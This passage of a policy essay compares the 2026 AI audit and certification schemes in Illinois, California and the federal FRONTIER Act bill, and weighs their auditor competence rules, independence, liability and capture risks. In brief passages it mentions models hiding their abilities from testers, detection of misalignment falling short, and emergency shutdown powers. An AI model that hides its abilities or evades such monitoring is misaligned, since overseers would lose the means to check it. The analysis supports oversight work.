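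The best protection is a narrow mandate that courts can enforce. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed one for government testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He would limit the power to block a model to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the other three, with safeguards against political favouritism. Automated research is the loosest of these categories, since almost any improvement in AI might speed up one of the others. With a narrower mandate, a board will also have to ignore unforeseen dangers more often, unless it can ask the legislature to extend the mandate temporarily.

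### Where AI certifiers are already exposed

Most outside evaluators of frontier models cannot block a release, so there is little risk that they will reject too many models. Capture by developers is the more urgent danger, because evaluators depend on them for access. Still, the pressures that cause drift are already visible.

It will be hard to tell whether a certifier requires renewals because they are needed or because they bring in income, since AI systems do change quickly. Milad Pira, a professor at California State University, Bakersfield, told KERO that companies should repeat audits every six to 12 months. A TÜV company that sells audits would give the same advice. A certifier can make its motives easier to check by tying each re-examination to a change in the system or to evidence from its use, and by reporting how many re-examinations found a fault.

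The pressure to widen scope will be strongest where there are few clients. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require only about five companies to retain a licensed verification organization, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. If two of the five hire the same certifier, that certifier can grow only by finding more to examine in each of them or by persuading Congress to cover smaller companies.

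Established evaluators also help write the conditions for outside evaluations, as METR did with the voluntary standard AEF-1. They know the work best, and the conditions protect them from developers who offer too little time and access, such as four days with only a chat interface. But if a legislature made such a standard compulsory, these evaluators would in effect decide who may compete with them. A newcomer that can find planted faults should be able to qualify even if it uses different methods.

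A self-regulatory body would worsen that conflict. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to model one on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. If employees of the leading AI companies controlled the body's board, they would be in the same position as North Carolina's dentists, because they could decide whether a cheaper competitor's model was safe. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new expert agency. It would have no competitors to exclude, though Niskanen would expect its officials to seek a larger budget.

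The Virginia bill shows how a law can push a certifier toward defensive refusals. The state would have to revoke a verification organization's licence if a system it had verified caused material harm of the kind the organization was supposed to prevent, although officials could first let it fix the problem. Even a ranking system that stays within its agreed error limit will miss some critically ill patients, so a cautious organization would refuse to verify such systems, while a less scrupulous one could verify them and then deny that the system had caused any particular death. The bill also lets each organization protect itself by proposing its own definition of acceptable risk, subject to the state's approval. Revocation should depend on whether the error rate exceeded the agreed limit and whether the certifier should have noticed.

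METR's record offers mild encouragement that evaluators won't simply defend their past decisions. It accepted Anthropic's low estimate of risk in March, then criticised the company's methods in October. But METR had not certified a model, and no hospital or government had relied on its signature. Such criticism would be much more awkward for an evaluator whose certificate had put a product on the market.

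### Is Amodei's plan regulatory capture?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an outline for federal legislation published on 30 November, calls for mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the plan targets companies at or near the frontier. Government agencies or private bodies they authorise would do the testing, and officials could stop a model's training, internal use or release. A company would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

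Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as arguing that the costs are fixed, so large companies with a single family of models can absorb them but businesses that build many small custom models cannot. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he had called an earlier proposal a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences.

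A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. In August, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion of annual revenue, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), so it would pay less than 0.01%. A startup with $20 million of revenue would pay 25%. If the law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, the startup would pay nothing and the smallest company covered would pay 1%.

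The dispute depends on who is exempt. Sacks says that Anthropic's lobbyists are promoting a draft bill that covers any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) gives about 10²⁷ for the leading models, 100 times as much. Sacks added that a startup adapting an openly available model of that size would "presumably" take on all the duties, as quoted in OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. He had been less dismissive in October, saying that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

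Amodei had answered the general charge in August, when he wrote in a public exchange with the investor Gavin Baker that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, and Anthropic has asked the government to test frontier models more strictly than others. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made a similar argument in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. These replies are reasonable for the earlier laws, but they don't address the threshold in the draft that Sacks described.

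Some parts of the November plan would clearly hurt Anthropic. A waiting period that applied only to the strongest models would give its rivals two or three months to catch up. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the rules, and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws. A company seeking protection from regulators would normally ask for the opposite. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that companies could game the risk reports and that the audits might lack enforcement power, whereas Sacks fears that the audits would crush competitors.

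In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks also denied that the evaluator METR was independent, citing its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has disclosed personal ties to company staff, which justify keeping the people who have them off those companies' cases. But the ties don't show that METR changed a finding, and its October review is evidence that it didn't.

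By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Sacks has some evidence that Anthropic is trying to shape the law, which the company openly admits, but he has not shown that the proposed law would depart from the public interest. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. If a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could help someone make a weapon, it would be just as dangerous coming from a small company, and exempting small companies would leave a gap in the law. If such models are harmless, the low threshold mostly burdens competitors. Testers could largely settle this by measuring what models of that size can do.

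Anthropic could also make its intentions clearer by publishing the draft and saying which exemptions it would accept. Sacks's charge would be much stronger if Anthropic's lobbyists resisted a higher threshold after tests had shown the smaller models to be harmless, and much weaker if they agreed to the change and accepted the waiting period for only Anthropic and its closest rivals.

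## Judging the American schemes of 2026

In 2026 Illinois passed a law that requires outside audits of the largest AI developers, and California passed two laws about who may check AI systems. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would license some of the checkers. The Illinois law and the federal bill apply only to developers of frontier models, so neither would show whether a hospital's ranking system works. California's laws cover AI systems of any kind, but they don't require anyone to have a system checked.

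### What the Illinois auditors will check

Illinois was the first state to make an audit compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July (DLA Piper, 2026), after it passed the state senate 52–5 and the house 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). California and New York already required large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* points out that a developer writes that commitment for itself.

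The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enrolled, covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as the risk that its model helps someone make a weapon that kills more than 50 people. Each company must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

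The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report. This is a compliance audit, as described earlier. The law lists ten subjects the framework must address, from thresholds for dangerous abilities to the security of unreleased models, but it mostly lets the developer decide what to promise about each, so a company with weak promises could still pass.

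The Illinois Act limits the audit to the section on frameworks and related reports, although Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the Act. The duty to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours is in a different section, so an auditor would come across an unreported incident mainly by checking the framework's commitments on handling incidents.

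The timing is also awkward because the duty to have a framework starts on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor. An audit in early 2028 would have very little compliance with the Illinois law to examine, though most of the companies covered already publish frameworks that the auditor could review. The audit provisions set no deadline for completing the audit.

After receiving the report, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. They can request access to the report, but the law allows redactions in that version too. The developer must describe and justify its redactions, but the officials judging the justification can't see the removed passages unless they obtain them another way, perhaps through an investigation.

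During the audit, the auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, without redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. Some of these precautions are sensible for secrets that a foreign government would like to steal. But the American accounting inspectors described earlier catch bad audits by reading the auditor's file, and if the auditor can't take notes, the file will contain little for inspectors to read. Illinois could let the developer keep the auditor's notes in a secure room, on condition that the developer doesn't alter or destroy them.

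### What "demonstrated competence" means

Illinois requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence" to perform the audit. The law's one example of such competence is experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

The example concerns the firm's past, so a consultancy could cite two such experts it had hired for an earlier project, even if neither worked on the audit. The general wording is stricter, since competence "to perform the audit" ought to mean the competence of the team doing this audit, and a court might read it that way. But the audit provisions don't name anyone to whom the firm must demonstrate its competence. No official approves auditors in advance, and there is no examination or register, so in practice the developer decides whether its own auditor is good enough.

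The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Accountants have such standards, but for testing whether a frontier model hides its abilities, there are only voluntary conditions and methods that experts still dispute. A firm could fully follow accounting standards, confirm that a developer ran every promised test, and still not notice that the tests were useless.

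If a developer hires an unqualified auditor, the state can seek a civil penalty. According to *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026), a guide from the technology vendor Carahsoft, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. Private citizens have no right to sue under it, according to LegiScan's summary. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion in August, at which it would take in $1 million in about eight minutes. Bad publicity would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

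The independence rules are clearer than the competence test. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest. But nothing stops the developer from replacing an auditor the following year for being too thorough.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the California bill that also surveys other states. Their support doesn't show that the law is weak, but an audit of their own promises by a firm they select is about the least threatening outside scrutiny a legislature could impose.

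Illinois could improve its test of auditors' competence without rewriting the law. According to LegiScan, the state's emergency management agency must issue guidance. If its authority extends to audits, the agency could say that firms show competence by naming their team members and publishing the team's recent results on models with planted faults. Developers wouldn't have to follow the guidance, but a developer that hired a firm without such results would have to explain why.

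### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California's SB 813 originally set how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. Legislators replaced that text with a plan for certifying AI, then rewrote the plan several times. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive summaries, which show that the rewrites steadily reduced how much a certificate would help a developer in court.

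In the first AI version, the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year periods. A certificate from one of these bodies would have been an affirmative defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. If a patient's family sued the developer of the ranking system, the developer could have defeated the claim by proving that the system was certified when the patient was harmed. The next version replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the family could have overturned with enough evidence.

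Later drafts dropped the presumption too. By June 2026 the bill proposed a seven-member state commission that would write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for systems that went well beyond it. In July an Assembly committee proposed the wording that survived. Under that wording, when someone alleges that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit took place to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

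This rule is much better for patients, because the developer can show the judge its audit and the family can show that nobody followed up the patients who went home. The wording refers to whether an audit was performed, not whether the system passed, so a judge could also hear about an unfavourable audit. That may discourage a nervous developer from commissioning one.

The change also removed most of the reason for developers to volunteer for assessment. Under the enacted law, nobody has to hire an independent verification organization to develop, sell or use AI in California. A developer that pays for an assessment gets some evidence for a future lawsuit and something to show customers. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, had already heard at its own workshop that industry demand was weak. Demand is more likely to come from buyers such as hospitals.

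SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, although an essay from the Institute for Law & AI describes it as having failed.

### Who decides under SB 813

The final version has no commission. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish application requirements and criteria for verification organizations by 1 January 2028, along with procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Applicants will submit their qualifications, benchmarks and methods, with documents that let the agency verify their claims.

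The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the company it assesses. The law doesn't require a practical test, but the agency may add one. If an applicant wanted to assess hospital systems, the agency could ask it to have an emergency physician on the team and to review 20 trial files, some with planted faults.

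The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that no commission of seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and all the other fields that use AI. The criticism was fair, but removing the commission left the same range of subjects to an agency whose staff are mostly generalists. To get expert advice, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers can expose each other's self-serving proposals, though they may also agree on rules that suit all their companies and burden newcomers. The agency should publish what each group recommended and explain where it disagreed.

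The agency may suspend or drop a verification organization for reasons such as false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses or conduct that casts doubt on its competence. The organization must report each year on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. These reports would help an outsider notice gradual changes in its methods or independence. The law doesn't require the agency to re-examine any finished assessment, so the agency could easily learn about incompetence only after a lawsuit.

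### The register of auditors

AB 1405, which became law on the same day as SB 813, creates a public register of AI auditors. Its "covered" audits examine the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Someone who only measures what a model can do would probably not have to register.

The register must open by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which includes the final text. From that day, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. An earlier draft set the date at 1 January 2027, which may partly explain why law firms' summaries disagree about the deadline.

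To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications, the laws it audits against and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It must also file an operating procedure that names the standards it uses and gives the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The state doesn't have to check that the methods work, and it must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. But a firm will have to print its registration number on its advertisements, and a hospital manager could easily mistake that number for approval.

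The law's standards for finished audits are more useful. The report must state what the auditor couldn't assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access. Under this rule, SecureBio's report on OpenAI's model would have had to mention the missing day if it left a material gap. Auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for ten years, so a second team could later check their conclusions. They may not audit their own work, and an audit team must together have the skills the audit requires. The law also protects an auditor's employees from retaliation if they report misconduct to the state.

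The enacted law forbids an individual to seek, negotiate or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit, but an auditor may apply for one as soon as the audit is over. Earlier drafts included a 12-month ban on auditors taking jobs with a company they had audited, which would have addressed the risk that auditors go easy on a possible future employer. Legislators dropped that ban, although press accounts, including KERO's, describe it as part of the law. The law does forbid a firm to assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, they held a responsible job at the company connected with the subject of the audit. This keeps former employees from reviewing their own decisions.

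AB 1405 treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's own standards as meeting its rules on independence and competence, including any additional professional standards that the agency adopts later. If in 2030 the agency required every auditor to pass a test with planted faults, accounting firms could argue that they were exempt. When the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it refers the case to the state accountancy board. That board is badly placed to judge whether someone tested a model properly, although accountants have mature rules on independence and record-keeping, and their code requires them to be competent for the work they accept.

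The register's cost could also be a problem. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The law caps registration fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, but if 40 auditors registered and had to cover the full estimated cost, each would pay $125,000 to $250,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this, while a university group or a small non-profit might give up auditing. The legislature should let small auditors pay less and make up the difference from general taxes.

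### The September order and the November report

Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, issued in September, directed state agencies to speed up work on both laws. The order could bring the register forward, but the ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029. It also convened experts to recommend further changes and to advise on how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model.

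Their advice went into *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the Government Operations Agency released in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its main proposals. The state, not the companies, would set baseline standards. Independent testers would check a model during training, development and use. Officials could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

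The report also proposes licences and suggests that the state could assign auditors to developers. Assignment would address the main weakness that Illinois and SB 813 share. The suggestion is notable because one of the report's four named advisers was Gillian Hadfield, whose own proposal for regulatory markets would normally let developers pick their regulator. The others were Jason Goldman, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, who have all worked in or advised the federal government on technology.

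If the state both wrote the standards and assigned the auditors, developers would have much less influence over the result and the governor would have more. A future administration could assign the harshest auditor on the list to a company it disliked, or the most lenient to a company it favored. Choosing auditors by lot from those qualified for the case would prevent that at almost no cost. State-written standards and state-assigned auditors are still only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide what to do with them.

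### Two kinds of check in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July, but it has not become law. The bill would require a "large" developer to have an annual audit of its compliance with its own framework, under a competence test for auditors copied almost word for word from Illinois. A "very large" developer would also need a licensed verification organization to assess whether its framework, safeguards and monitoring were adequate.

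| | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Required checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus continuing assessment of adequacy |

The auditor who checks compliance would not need a licence. Under a June discussion draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, licensed bodies would have done both jobs, according to the California committee's analysis. The draft also had a Center for AI Standards and Innovation issue the licences. The July bill gives that power to a new under secretary for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. That makes someone politically answerable for each licence, but moves the decision further from the people who test models.

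### Getting and losing a federal licence

An applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would make developers correct faults, and the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. To grant a licence, the under secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate to ensure acceptable safety in the models the applicant assessed.

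This goes far beyond what Illinois requires, because an official examines the methods and the people before the work starts. But the requirement may be impossible to satisfy if taken literally. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk of misalignment, and the British team that looked for hidden abilities did worse than chance. No honest applicant could promise that its methods would "ensure" safety against such problems. The duty to hire a verification organization begins one year after the under secretary licenses the first one with capacity to take a client, so if no applicant met the test, the duty would never begin. If officials applied the test loosely, they would be vouching for methods that don't exist. The bill would be stronger if it required applicants to state which faults they could find, how often they had found them in trials, and which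 risks they couldn't yet assess.

Expert panels on particular catastrophic risks would advise the under secretary on granting and revoking licences. Separate panels make sense, since each risk needs different expertise. The bill leaves the panels' members, terms and voting rules to regulations, which the under secretary would have to write within 180 days. It doesn't require the panels' advice to be public, so the under secretary could reject it without the public knowing. Congress should require each panel to publish its vote and reasons, with secrets removed, and the under secretary to answer in writing.

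The bill would also require the under secretary to revoke a licence on certain findings. Some concern the organization's conduct, such as a misleading plan or lost independence. Another is that its methods are obsolete, which is a useful ground in a field that changes this fast. The most demanding is that models the organization verified turn out not to be acceptably safe. In that case, the organization keeps its licence only if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and the failure happened because the developer ignored it.

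That exception encourages candour, because a verification organization that suspects a fault in a client's monitoring would protect itself by reporting it, even if the client was furious. The Virginia bill discussed earlier had no such protection for an organization that gave a correct warning. Organizations might list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves. Officials could limit this by asking them to rank their warnings and by recording which ones proved justified.

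Revocation may not be a credible threat, however, if only two organizations hold licences and share about five clients.

### Reports the developer can't hold back

A verification organization would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. Federal officials would see the findings before the developer could argue about them, and could ask for the full supporting evidence. But under the Illinois law, the developer receives the report first and removes what it considers confidential.

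The developer then has 14 days to tell the organization what it will do about the recommendations. The organization has seven days after that to give its opinion on whether this is enough, and the developer must send that opinion to the government within 30 days of receiving the original report. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the organization must report again within seven days. An organization that had relied on Anthropic's filter against chemical and biological misuse, which had an eleven-month gap, would have had a week to report after realising its finding was no longer valid, but the bill could not have made it discover the gap any sooner.

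The organization would also have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, but the bill doesn't require any such back-checks. Since so few developers would qualify as very large, the government could afford to repeat part of every assessment.

The bill would let the secretary suspend a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Its conditions look like an improvement on the June order against Anthropic. The secretary would have to give the facts and reasons for a final order in writing. If the secretary had published relevant methods, staff would have to apply them first. But a secretary who had published none could skip the technical assessment, which gives the department an odd reason not to publish any. The secretary would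 also have to consult the under secretary but could ignore the advice.

### What counts as acceptable risk

The bill defines acceptable safety as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and likelihood of both. Verification organizations would apply this definition, so specialists would decide whether the benefits outweigh the risk, which is the decision they have the least claim to make.

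Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year, but each year might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1% a year, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes easily. At 6%, the expected loss is $60 billion and it fails. Well-informed people disagree about such probabilities by more than a factor of six. Even if they agreed, many would object to a gamble in which customers and shareholders received most of the benefits while everyone bore the risk.

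Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but an FDA official is accountable for the decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private organization hired by the developer would weigh them first, perhaps without disclosing the numbers it used. The under secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments and could use them to set limits for particular risks. The organization would then determine whether a model was within those limits.

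### Immunity for the certifier

A licensed verification organization would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The plaintiff would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The exception would not cover financial losses, so a business that lost a billion dollars could not sue the organization.

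Some protection is reasonable, because a non-profit with a few million dollars couldn't pay for a disaster on that scale, and an insurer might refuse to cover it. Without immunity, perhaps only very large or reckless firms would apply. But the bill also removes liability for ordinary carelessness, which makes a court much less likely to uncover what the organization knew. Victims could not demand documents until the organization had had a chance to ask the judge to dismiss the case. Capping damages at the amount of insurance the organization can reasonably buy would protect it from ruin and still make carelessness expensive.

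The bill has one unusually good provision against drift. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many organizations held licences, whether they could meet demand, what threatened their independence and what kept competitors out. Congress would not have to rely on the licensed organizations for this information.

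The bill also lets the under secretary raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. This should reassure startups, and it stops officials from adding smaller companies to enlarge their own department. But if a future model were dangerous with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to change the law before anyone had to assess it.

### Connecticut and Virginia

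Two other states have moved more cautiously. Connecticut has a pilot programme under SB 5, and Virginia has chosen to study verification organizations before licensing any. Neither has produced results that could settle arguments about the larger schemes. A pilot would be most useful if it gave several organizations the same systems to assess, including some with planted faults, and published how often they agreed and what they missed. A study based only on hearings will mostly collect opinions from people who want the contracts or are worried about the costs.

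### Is the audit profession ready?

Business groups argue that these laws rely on a profession that barely exists. The California committee quotes a letter about AB 1405 in which the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other associations called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They complained that it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and enough people to do complex audits. They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials and face consequences for negligence.

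The committee replied that the missing framework was the reason to legislate, because someone has to establish who may conduct audits and what standards apply. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supported SB 813, likewise argued that without a baseline for evaluators, their weaknesses will matter more as AI becomes more capable.

The business groups are right about the shortage of auditors, but waiting would not end it, because few people will train for audits that nobody has to buy. Registering auditors doesn't give them the skill to find hidden faults either. The laws should require the checks that auditors can already do, and expand as their methods improve. The modest Illinois audit has an advantage over the federal bill here, because auditors can already check compliance but can offer only opinions on whether safeguards against loss of control are adequate.

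### Would each state have its own rules?

TechNet also warned that California's standards would add to a patchwork of state rules. It cited Connecticut's pilot and a proposal in Ohio, and predicted that developers would face several sets of "best practices" that might conflict. People in many states use the same AI models, so a developer could pay for several audits that cover nearly the same questions.

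Legislators answered part of this objection before SB 813 passed. They dropped the state's own two-tier standards, told the agency to align its criteria with existing ones where practicable, and asked it to accept audits that companies had already done for similar purposes. For frontier models, the conflict also looks smaller than TechNet feared. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds in California and New York. The FRONTIER Act repeats so much of the Illinois audit requirement that one audit could probably satisfy both laws.

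The objection remains stronger for ordinary AI products. A company that sells a ranking system in 30 states could need 30 assessments if each state recognised different verification organisations. States could avoid this by recognising each other's verification organisations, as accreditors already do. They should first require evidence of how well those organisations perform on shared test cases, since otherwise developers would go to the state with the easiest requirements.

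### Letting developers choose

Critics such as AI Frontiers object that developers choose and pay the people who check them. Every scheme here allows this except the unenacted proposal in California's November report. Legislators have responded with bans on fees that depend on the result. SB 813, for instance, allows payment at reasonable market rates but not on terms tied to the findings.

These bans stop a developer from offering a bonus for a pass, but an auditor can still worry about losing next year's contract. Random assignment and central payment helped solve that problem in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act makes it harder to hide an unwelcome finding, but the organization still decides how hard to look and how strongly to word the report.

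Supporters can reply that developers need some choice, because an assigned auditor might lack the right skills or work for a competitor. The government could meet both concerns by letting a developer object to particular auditors for stated reasons, then choosing at random from the rest. The FRONTIER Act would need only a short amendment to do this, since it already creates a pool of licensed auditors and an official to oversee it. If only one organization were licensed, random selection would be impossible, but the government could still fix the fee and the length of the appointment.

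On paper, the FRONTIER Act has the best arrangements for qualifying assessors and learning what they find, although its licensing standard is impossible to meet and its immunity is generous. Illinois sets a firm date and gives auditors a job they can do, but has almost no control over who does it. California's two laws would be the most useful to the hospital if the agency adds a practical test and the legislature ends the exemption for accountants.

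| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is certified? | A large developer's compliance with its framework and related duties | The risks of any AI system, if someone asks for an assessment | Controls needed to comply with state law | Adequacy of the largest developers' safeguards; a separate audit covers compliance |
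| Who decides? | The auditor | The verification organization; a state agency designates it | The auditor | The verification organization; an under secretary licenses it with advice from expert panels |
| What qualifies the certifier? | "Demonstrated competence", with no approval in advance | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registration, and a team with the necessary skills; accountants follow their own rules | Official approval of its independence, methods and staff |
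| How is that enforced? | Civil penalties on the developer | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the register; the accountancy board handles accountants | Revocation, including for unsafe models it had verified without a proper warning |
| Who chooses and pays? | The developer | Whoever wants the assessment, usually the developer | Usually the company under audit | The developer |
| What limits drift? | Published reports, with redactions | Yearly reports on methods and funding | Fees capped at cost; reports of misconduct from the public | Yearly review by the Government Accountability Office; officials can't widen the scheme by lowering its thresholds |
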